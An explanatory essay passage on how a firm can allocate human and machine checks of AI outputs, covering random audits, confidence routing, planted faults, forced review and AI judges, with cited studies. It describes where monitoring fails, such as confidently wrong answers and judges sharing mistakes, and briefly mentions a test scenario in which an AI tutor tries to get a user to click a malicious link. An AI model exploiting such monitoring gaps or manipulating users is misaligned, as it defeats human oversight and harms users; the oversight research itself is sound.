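Neyman allocation also requires error rates that nobody knows beforehand. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, proposes running the same small number of trials for each question, then using the results to plan a second round. This can go wrong when errors are rare. If the firm began by checking 20 routine outputs, it would have an 82% chance of finding no errors, in which case the formula would give routine outputs no further checks. Setting a minimum number of checks for each group would prevent this. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the allocation as results come in.

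### Why some checks should stay random

A firm that checks only niche outputs depends on its list of which kinds of output are often wrong. Like a user who has stopped checking, it won't notice when that list goes out of date.

Tax authorities have the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It also uses the results to train a model that helps choose which other returns to audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past random audits to simulate several ways of choosing 600 returns a year:

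| How the simulation chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest predicted, about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |

A small random share therefore made the estimate much better and cost little. It did not increase the tax recovered, even over several years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the targeted audits already covered varied returns, partly because the model's predictions were imperfect. They warn that this variety might not be enough in a larger population. The simulation also began with two years of random audits, so even the purely targeted method started with fairly good information about where the errors were.

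The questions an AI system gets wrong can change quickly because companies replace their models so often. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that the old version of a small open model answered correctly and the new version got wrong. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. Five of the updates they studied raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, each of these five new models failed 17 to 40 problems that its predecessor had solved.

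The firm could not have found all of these by checking only the answers about which the old model was less confident. On a multiple-choice test, the old model had tended to be less confident about the answers that went wrong, but on programming problems its confidence was often little better than chance at identifying them. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

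Behaviour can also change between announced updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, and its answer to the same request the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the system was the cause, but a model's answers can also vary by chance.

Users change too. A map that classes all tax questions as routine will miss the bookkeeper's move from filing dates to pension treaties.

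The firm could guard against this by using 20 of its 200 checks on randomly chosen routine outputs, though it would then find about 27 errors instead of 30. If the routine error rate rose from 1% to 5%, these random checks would find about 10 errors over ten months, compared with 2 at the old rate. But the model would make 450 routine errors a month in the meantime, so the firm should also add random checks whenever the model changes.

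### Routing by confidence

Topic is a crude guide to risk, since most niche answers in the example are right. Confidence-based routing tries to pick out the individual outputs that are likely to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The system gives each output a confidence score. The simplest way is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. Other methods measure how often repeated answers agree, or use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, as in the experiment that highlighted uncertain numbers in red.
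2. The firm finds out which outputs in a sample are right and compares this with their scores.
3. It chooses a threshold, either to fit the number of checks it can afford or to keep errors among the unchecked outputs below a limit.
4. Outputs with scores below the threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest go straight to the user.
5. Reviewers also check a random sample of the outputs above the threshold, so the firm can tell when the threshold needs to change.

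A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence should be right. But a well-calibrated model's scores can still be useless for choosing what to check. In the firm's example, 97.6% of all outputs are right, so a model that gave every output 97.6% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though its scores would not separate likely errors from the rest.

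Routing needs confidence scores that tend to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones, a property researchers call discrimination. Suppose a model gives every routine output 99% confidence and every niche output 95%. If only 85% of the niche outputs are right, the model is overconfident about them, but a threshold of 97% would still send exactly those outputs to a reviewer. The firm can correct poor calibration with the sample in step 2, but it can't correct scores that are the same for right and wrong answers.

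Current models' confidence scores are somewhat informative but often too high. Choi and colleagues found that answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate. But all eight models they tested were overconfident on questions that included images, one of them by almost 60 percentage points.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than other Google models that did better. The questions were deliberately unusual, such as asking for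 the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, so these scores may not reflect ordinary work. They do suggest that a firm should test the confidence scores again when it changes models.

### How much is left to inspect

*The Checking Problem* measured how much confidence scores can reduce checking. It tested four models on six kinds of document work from regulated financial firms, such as extracting fees from fund documents and comparing names against a list. Each model worked in three ways: doing only the task, doing it with cited sources and a confidence score for each item, and doing all of that and then reviewing its own work.

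The paper used half of the cases to set a threshold meant to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output, then tested it on the other half.

| How the model worked | Output a person must inspect | Setups that stayed within the 1% limit on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With a review of its own work as well | 44% | 16 of 20 |

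The plain version stayed within the error limit only because a person would inspect everything. Confidence scores roughly halved the amount to inspect but let through too many errors in 3 of the 20 setups. Self-review kept to the limit in 16 setups, compared with 17 for confidence scores. That difference is far too small to support the paper's description of self-review as the only method that failed to keep to the limit. Self-review also took 2.3 times as long as the plain version.

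The halving is impressive given how weak the scores were. A right item scored higher than a wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries of real company filings, the figure was 52%. No people took part in the test, so the results don't show how many errors reviewers would find in the half they inspected.

The model that scored 0.927 overall but only 0.319 on reconciliation was roughly at chance when deciding whether a statement matched the records, and it got the amount of the discrepancy right far less often. The other three models scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on reconciliation. A firm using the first model should have a person do or check every reconciliation, whatever the confidence score. If the firm switched to one of the others, it could move most of those checks to other tasks. Firms therefore have to assess risk for each combination of model and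 task.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending checks to the answers a model is less confident in helps least if the model is just as confident on niche subjects as on familiar ones. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, local businesses and toys from particular catalogues without looking anything up, and to rate their confidence. Almost all of the films they recommended were in the catalogue, but only 39–51% of the toys were, because many of the toys appear on few websites.

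Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every model and catalogue. The models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points. Filtering out low-confidence recommendations changed the share of invented or unlisted items by at most 1.65 percentage points.

Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how good each recommendation was instead of how likely it was to be in the catalogue. A more specific question might give better scores. But the problem is not limited to recommendations, since *I-CALM* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 mini were also worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones.

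In the firm's example, if the model's confidence were unrelated to whether an output was niche or wrong, checking the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence scores would find about 5 errors, the same as checking by volume. If the model were more confident on niche outputs, all 200 checks might go to routine outputs and find about 2 errors. The firm can avoid this by setting aside some checks for niche outputs, whatever their scores.

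Sometimes no confidence score could help enough, because the model has too few right answers to choose from. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested models on diagnosing rare diseases from patients' symptoms. Eight small models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases involving the rarest diseases. Suppose a hospital wanted to accept the model's first choice in the 10% of cases where it was most confident. Even if the scores picked out every right answer, at most 46% of the accepted diagnoses would be right. In general,

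accuracy of accepted answers ≤ share of all answers that are right ÷ share of answers accepted

Larger models put the right diagnosis first in 16–22% of these cases, so this limit no longer ruled out an accurate selection. With the small models, the hospital would need a better source of diagnoses before better routing could help.

### When a hard case reaches a person

Routing also assumes that people can help with the hard cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with questions on factual research, science, logic and long texts, and with conversations where people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three people also answered each question without seeing the model's answer. They were online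 workers with experience of evaluating AI, not experts in the subjects, and they could search the web.

On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between them by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a method that always chose correctly between them would have been right about 78% of the time.

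The AI's confidence helped identify hard questions, but many of these were hard for people too. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and a person working alone was right 28.4% of the time. Routing worked worst in the conversations with AI assistants, where people did relatively well and might have helped most, because the AI's confidence there was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

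Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on 122 of the low-confidence questions. One group of people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split each question into smaller tasks, and people worked on those it was unsure about. The table shows how often individual people, or the answers assembled from their smaller tasks, were right:

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
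|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the candidate answers helped people substantially when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the improvement was small and could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So they were somewhat better than chance at spotting bad suggestions, but still accepted most of them, even though the AI was least sure about these questions.

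Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people who saw the wrong suggestions did no worse overall than people without help, who were also usually wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Many errors therefore seem to have gone uncorrected because the reviewer didn't know the answer, which more scepticism would not fix. Specialists might do much better.

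Splitting questions up helped with some research questions, where people could look up each fact separately, but it failed completely on the suspicious conversations. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The system split the conversation into ten tasks about topics like weeds and ground cover, and none of the tasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

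A protocol that records only how many hard cases reached a person would count all of these as checks. If the firm's reviewers rejected only 39% of wrong niche outputs, its 200 niche checks would catch about 12 errors instead of 30. Perfect checks spread in proportion to volume would catch only 5, but the firm would believe it had caught far more than 12. It could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known faults among the outputs.

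### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A check can be more useful if the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this method to audit an AI system that had looked for legally regulated data in published prediction models. For a sample of 1,000 publications, the human reviewer saw the source text and the relevant passages of law, but not the AI's labels or reasons. Based on the results, the researchers cut one of the AI's main counts to about 42% of its original size. A reviewer who had seen the AI's reasons might have accepted more of its labels, though the study did not test this.

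Independent judgements are also more useful when several people review the same output. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer from people working alone was right on 9 of the 20 low-confidence research questions. The majority answer from people who saw the AI's suggestions was right on only 6, the same number as the AI, even though their individual accuracy was slightly higher (37% compared with 32%). People working alone may have made different mistakes, which a majority vote can cancel out, while the suggestions may have led several people to the same mistake. With so few questions, the difference in majority answers could also be due to chance.

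A reviewer who works independently can expose an error even without finding the right answer. Suppose a reviewer answers 200 niche questions and gets 80% right, while the AI gets 30 wrong. If the two seldom make the same mistake, they will disagree on nearly all of those 30. They will also disagree on 34 questions that only the reviewer got wrong, so someone must take a second look at about 64 answers. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so the reviewer would miss about 6 of the 30 errors.

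Not all of the evidence that seeing an AI's verdict biases reviewers is strong. Ravikumar labelled catalogue items on a form that displayed an AI judge's verdict, then relabelled 59 of them with the verdict hidden and gave 95% the same label. But some of the catalogue entries shown for comparison had also changed, and the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Answering a question independently also takes longer than reading the AI's answer. It gives up some of AI's benefits too, since correct suggestions helped people in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A firm could try to keep both the independent judgment and the AI's help by asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, but the experiment did not test this order.

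Having a reviewer answer the question before reading the AI's answer would take more work than most errors in routine outputs justify. It makes more sense for the few outputs where errors are likely and expensive, provided the reviewer can answer the question. For example, a bookkeeper could read the pension article of a treaty and note the tax rate before opening the chatbot's answer. If she can't understand the article, the firm should send the question to a tax specialist.

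## Keeping reviewers alert, and handing checks to machines

Even when a firm sends its reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong, the reviewers still have to notice the errors, month after month, and they may get bored. The firm can try to keep them alert, or it can give some of the checking to software, which avoids that problem. Airports have long tried to keep staff alert by planting faults for them to find.

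### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, but they hardly ever see a real one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

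1. The system adds a fictional threat to the images of about 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether it had planted one.
3. If it had, she inspects the image again without the fictional threat, since the bag could also contain a real one.
4. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't react to a fictional threat in time sees a message that she missed it. Her score is the share of fictional threats she detects. In the European Union, screeners whose scores are too low must take extra training.

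Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who scored better on these also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. About 100 fictional threats were enough for a rough comparison of screeners, if the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. At this airport, 2.9% of images contained a fictional threat, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags.

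An office would take much longer to collect that much evidence. If the accounting firm's reviewers together check 200 AI outputs a month and 2.9% contain a planted fault, they will see about 6 planted faults a month. Reaching 100 would take 17 months, by which time the firm would probably have changed its AI model. The firm could plant faults in a fifth of the outputs and reach 100 in two and a half months, but its reviewers would then have less time for real errors.

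The airport's data also leave out false alarms, because the system recorded only whether screeners detected or missed each fictional threat. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete prerecorded images of bags, including some without threats.

These results show that planted threats can measure how well people detect real ones. The study did not compare the screeners with a group who saw no planted threats, so it does not show whether planting threats improves detection.

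### Do planted faults improve detection?

Laboratory experiments have tested this more directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched displays for a letter T among letter Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T and, if so, where. Some students saw the added displays in a single burst, half of them with a T, while others saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, all with a T.

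Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched slightly longer before deciding there was no T. A later experiment suggested that the extra displays helped mainly by making Ts seem more common, not just by giving feedback.

Planting faults could therefore add a lot of work. The scattered displays raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. If 1% of routine AI answers are wrong, the firm would have to add about 32 faulty answers to every 100 real ones to reach 25%. Planting faults at the airport's rate would add much less work, but faults would still be rare, so it might do little to change what reviewers expect.

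False alarms could also be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. A method that makes people readier to report errors could therefore also lead to more false alarms.

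That happened in earlier research reported in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Of seven attempts to help people find rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. The students searching for Ts may have avoided extra false alarms because a T is easy to recognise once you look straight at it. A wrong answer about a tax treaty is harder to recognise, so reviewers who expect more errors would probably reject more right answers too.

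Feedback can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found this effect when people received feedback after every display, perhaps because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A firm should therefore tell reviewers about the planted faults they catch or miss, but probably should not congratulate them every time they approve a clean answer.

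Planting faults may also be no better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a test in which adding planted cases to breast cancer screening did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images.

### Planting the right faults

A second letter-search experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* shows why the choice of planted faults matters. In it, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted displays contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. When a letter appeared in a fifth of the planted displays, they improved only slightly at finding it.

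The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 32 students. The planted displays contained one letter four times as often as the other. Detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common planted letter, but they didn't look at more shapes before giving up. The planted displays seem to have redirected their attention rather than made their search more thorough.

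If the firm plants mostly arithmetic slips, its reviewers may learn to look for those. Suppose they catch 90% of arithmetic slips but only 30% of misread treaty exceptions. If four fifths of the planted faults are slips and the rest are misread exceptions, the reviewers will catch 78% of the planted faults. But if those proportions are reversed among the real errors in niche answers, they will catch only 42% of them.

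Planted faults can also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

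A later experiment suggests that visual flaws in the threat images matter less than the baggage they are placed in. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of fictional threats instead of 11.7% if none were badly aligned with the objects around them. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of simple, uncluttered baggage, where even a realistic weapon is easy to spot.

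By the same reasoning, a firm that wants to improve checks on niche answers should plant faults in niche answers. A false tax rate is easier to find in a short answer about a familiar tax than in a long answer about an obscure treaty.

The best faults to plant would be real errors the AI has made on similar questions. But the firm can't rely only on errors its reviewers have caught, because that would leave out the ones reviewers tend to miss. Specialists would need to check a random sample of accepted niche answers and add any errors they find. The firm should also include answers the specialists have confirmed as right, so that it can count false alarms.

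After a reviewer has judged an answer with a planted fault, the firm must restore the original and ask her to check it again, as airport screeners do with bags. Otherwise the planted fault could end up in a client's accounts, or she could miss a real error in the same answer. The firm must also update its collection of planted faults regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a firm may need to replace its faults faster, because a new model can make different mistakes.

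### Practising on failures and thinking first

Another approach is to let people experience failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated technical system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses in training, while others only heard that it could fail. The researchers then recorded how much participants looked at the information needed to verify each diagnosis.

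Trainees who had seen failures checked more thoroughly, but still didn't check everything they should have. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. This is good evidence that seeing failures can change behaviour and not just opinions, but the experiment was small and short. The aid also failed the same way in training and in the test, by giving a wrong diagnosis, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of failure. The letter-search experiments are a reason to doubt that it would.

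An interface can also make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. One design asked people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

People who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least useful to people already inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

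The AI in this experiment was simulated, but people using a real language model also checked more when Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted its uncertain numbers in red. Highlighting interrupts people only when the model's confidence is low, so users may object to it less than to a delay before every answer. It would not help people catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

A company that sells a chatbot has little reason to add a feature its customers dislike. An employer can require such a feature, but may undo its benefit by rewarding speed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

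### Forced review

Forced review makes a person examine some outputs that the system would normally handle alone. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose it in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. Their system would select which security alerts to show a sailor, and would show fewer when the sailor was busy. They recognise that this filtering could teach the crew to approve whatever the system does, so the system would also send sailors some alerts to review at regular intervals.

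Those who proposed forced review have not tested it. The idea has some support from the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, in which people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But forced review wouldn't change how reliable the AI is. It would only make people look at the AI's answers more often, and what they learned would depend on how many errors they saw.

If the firm made its reviewers check 20 random routine answers a month, they would find an error about once every five months. The other 99 checks might convince them that checking is pointless. Twenty niche answers a month would contain about three errors, which is probably enough to remind reviewers why they are checking. Making reviewers check routine answers would therefore be more useful if the firm planted errors in some of them.

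### Machine checkers on hard questions

A machine checker can examine every output equally thoroughly, which people can't do. In Anthropic's experiment, a machine checker stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But such a checker may still lack the knowledge to judge a niche answer.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models get worse at judging answers as questions get harder. They used 15 models, including GPT-4o, and about 4,400 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered the questions and also judged answers from all the models, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers treated a question as hard if few of the models could solve it.

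On harder questions, the models approved a smaller share of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. So where the first model makes more errors, a machine checker raises more false alarms but does not necessarily catch a smaller share of the errors.

False alarms matter because people have to investigate them. The accounting firm gets 1,000 niche answers a month, of which 150 are wrong, and its reviewers can check 200. Suppose a machine examines all 1,000 first, and reviewers start with the ones it flags. If reviewers catch every error they look at, the results depend on the machine as follows:

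| What the machine flags | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine checker | – | – | 30 |
| 70% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones | 105 | 43 | 108 |
| 70% of wrong answers, 30% of right ones | 105 | 255 | 58 |
| 40% of wrong answers, 30% of right ones | 60 | 255 | 38 |

These rates are invented, but they show that false alarms alone can remove almost two thirds of a machine's benefit. With more false alarms, reviewers find 28 extra errors instead of 78, even though the machine flags just as many wrong answers. A mediocre checker can still help reviewers choose what to check, unless it flags right answers as often as wrong ones.

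Answers that a machine approves need care too. In the third row of the table, the machine approves 640 niche answers, and 45 of them (7%) are wrong. That is seven times the error rate for routine answers that nobody has checked. If the firm labelled these answers "verified", its staff might trust them too much.

The value of a machine's approval also depends on how often the first model is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. However many answers such a system generates for a question, its chance of submitting a right one can't exceed

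share of accepted answers that are right = (share of answers right × share of right answers accepted) ÷ (share of all answers accepted)

With the checker in the third row, 93% of accepted niche answers are right. If the first model were right only 20% of the time, only 37% of the answers the same checker accepted would be right. A machine's approval is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right where the first model is wrong more often, even if the checker is no worse there.

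Zhou and colleagues also found that errors by stronger models are harder to catch. A firm that upgrades its main model may get fewer errors, but its old checker could miss a larger share of them. A stronger checker doesn't always solve this. GPT-4o sometimes helped no more as a checker than a much smaller model did when the model being checked was strong, or when the questions were very easy or very hard.

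Most of these models are now old, but the researchers saw that models that reason before answering also had trouble recognising right answers to hard questions. The questions counted as hard because models often got them wrong, not because their subjects were obscure. A checker might do worse on facts it has rarely seen, because it would have nothing to compare the answer with.

### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

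A second model helps most if it recognises errors that the first doesn't. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges of research reports and records of coding agents' work. Each judge decided whether an output met a specific requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions. The researchers compared 2,458 of these judgements with human labels.

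The best judges did about as well as people. Scores are averages of accuracy on requirements that the output met and on those it didn't:

| | Best model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding agents' work | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The researchers compared the mistakes that three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made as judges. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Some models were stricter than others. In coding, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

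This is encouraging, but the errors still seem to overlap more than they would by chance. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10% of outputs, and both are wrong about 16% of the outputs that at least one misjudges. They would then both be wrong about 2.8% of all outputs, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. The second judge would still expose most of the first one's mistakes, as long as someone looked into every disagreement.

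Iyengar's results for mathematics are less encouraging. A third of the wrong answers to one set of problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Two small models also tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

The two papers measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Iyengar looked only at wrong answers, and the judges had to work out whether each one was right. In Peng and colleagues' test, the judges had an explicit requirement and a record of the work, and the researchers had removed requirements that were too vague to check. A niche question is more like the mathematics test if the checker has to rely on its own knowledge. Models also shared errors in the medical genetics test, which is another reason not to treat agreement between them as proof.

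More votes won't necessarily help. A wrong answer that has a 20% chance of fooling each of three independent judges will fool a majority about 10% of the time, but one that has a 60% chance of fooling each judge will fool a majority about 65% of the time. Iyengar shows that voting can therefore make accepted answers less reliable overall, and finds that it did so for the mathematics problems but not for a set of difficult science questions. Peng and colleagues found that asking the same judge three to five times removed most of its random errors, but that further votes could not correct its consistent mistakes.

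### Giving the checker something to check against

Tests and sources can give a checker information that the first model did not use. A program that runs code can find a failure even if every model rates the code as correct. But it can find only the failures it tests for, and the tests supplied in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did not reveal the hidden defects.

For the bookkeeper's pension question, the most useful thing to give a second model would be the text of the treaty. The model would then only have to compare the answer with the text, rather than recall the treaty's terms, which may be exactly what the first model got wrong. That task is closer to the one on which leading judges matched people, though this is an inference, since Peng and colleagues did not test tax questions.

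Judges in their study sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement. A checker could likewise accept an answer that cites the right article of the treaty but ignores an exception further down. Judges of coding work also became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points, when they had to check four or five requirements at once. A firm should therefore ask its checker about one claim at a time when the record is long.

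Someone must still find the right treaty, including any later amendments. If the checker does the searching, it may find the wrong document, or the same misleading page that caused the original error. The firm can measure how often this happens by testing the checker on the same planted faults it gives its reviewers. A machine can work through thousands of these without getting tired, but old faults could overstate its accuracy, because a newer model's errors may be harder to catch.

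### What each method changes

The methods differ in whether they change how much people check, where they check, or how well they check:

| Method | What it mainly changes | Evidence | Main problem on niche questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Quality | Better detection in letter searches, but only of the kinds of target planted | Reviewers may learn to look for the wrong faults |
| Failures during training | Amount | More thorough checking in one small experiment | May not carry over to new kinds of failure |
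| Thinking before accepting advice | Quality | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but users disliked it | Reviewers may not know the answer |
| Forced review | Amount | Untested proposal | Reviewers may still miss unfamiliar errors |
| A second AI model | Amount and placement | Catches many errors that the first misses | More false alarms and shared mistakes |
| Tests and sources | Quality | Leading models match people at checking explicit requirements | A good test or source may not exist |

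A firm can combine these methods, but someone working alone has fewer options. The bookkeeper can't plant faults for herself without knowing where they are, and nobody will make her review anything. She can give a second model the pension article and ask it to compare each claim in the chatbot's answer with the text. She would then need to read the passages where the two models disagree, or the whole article if a mistake would be expensive.
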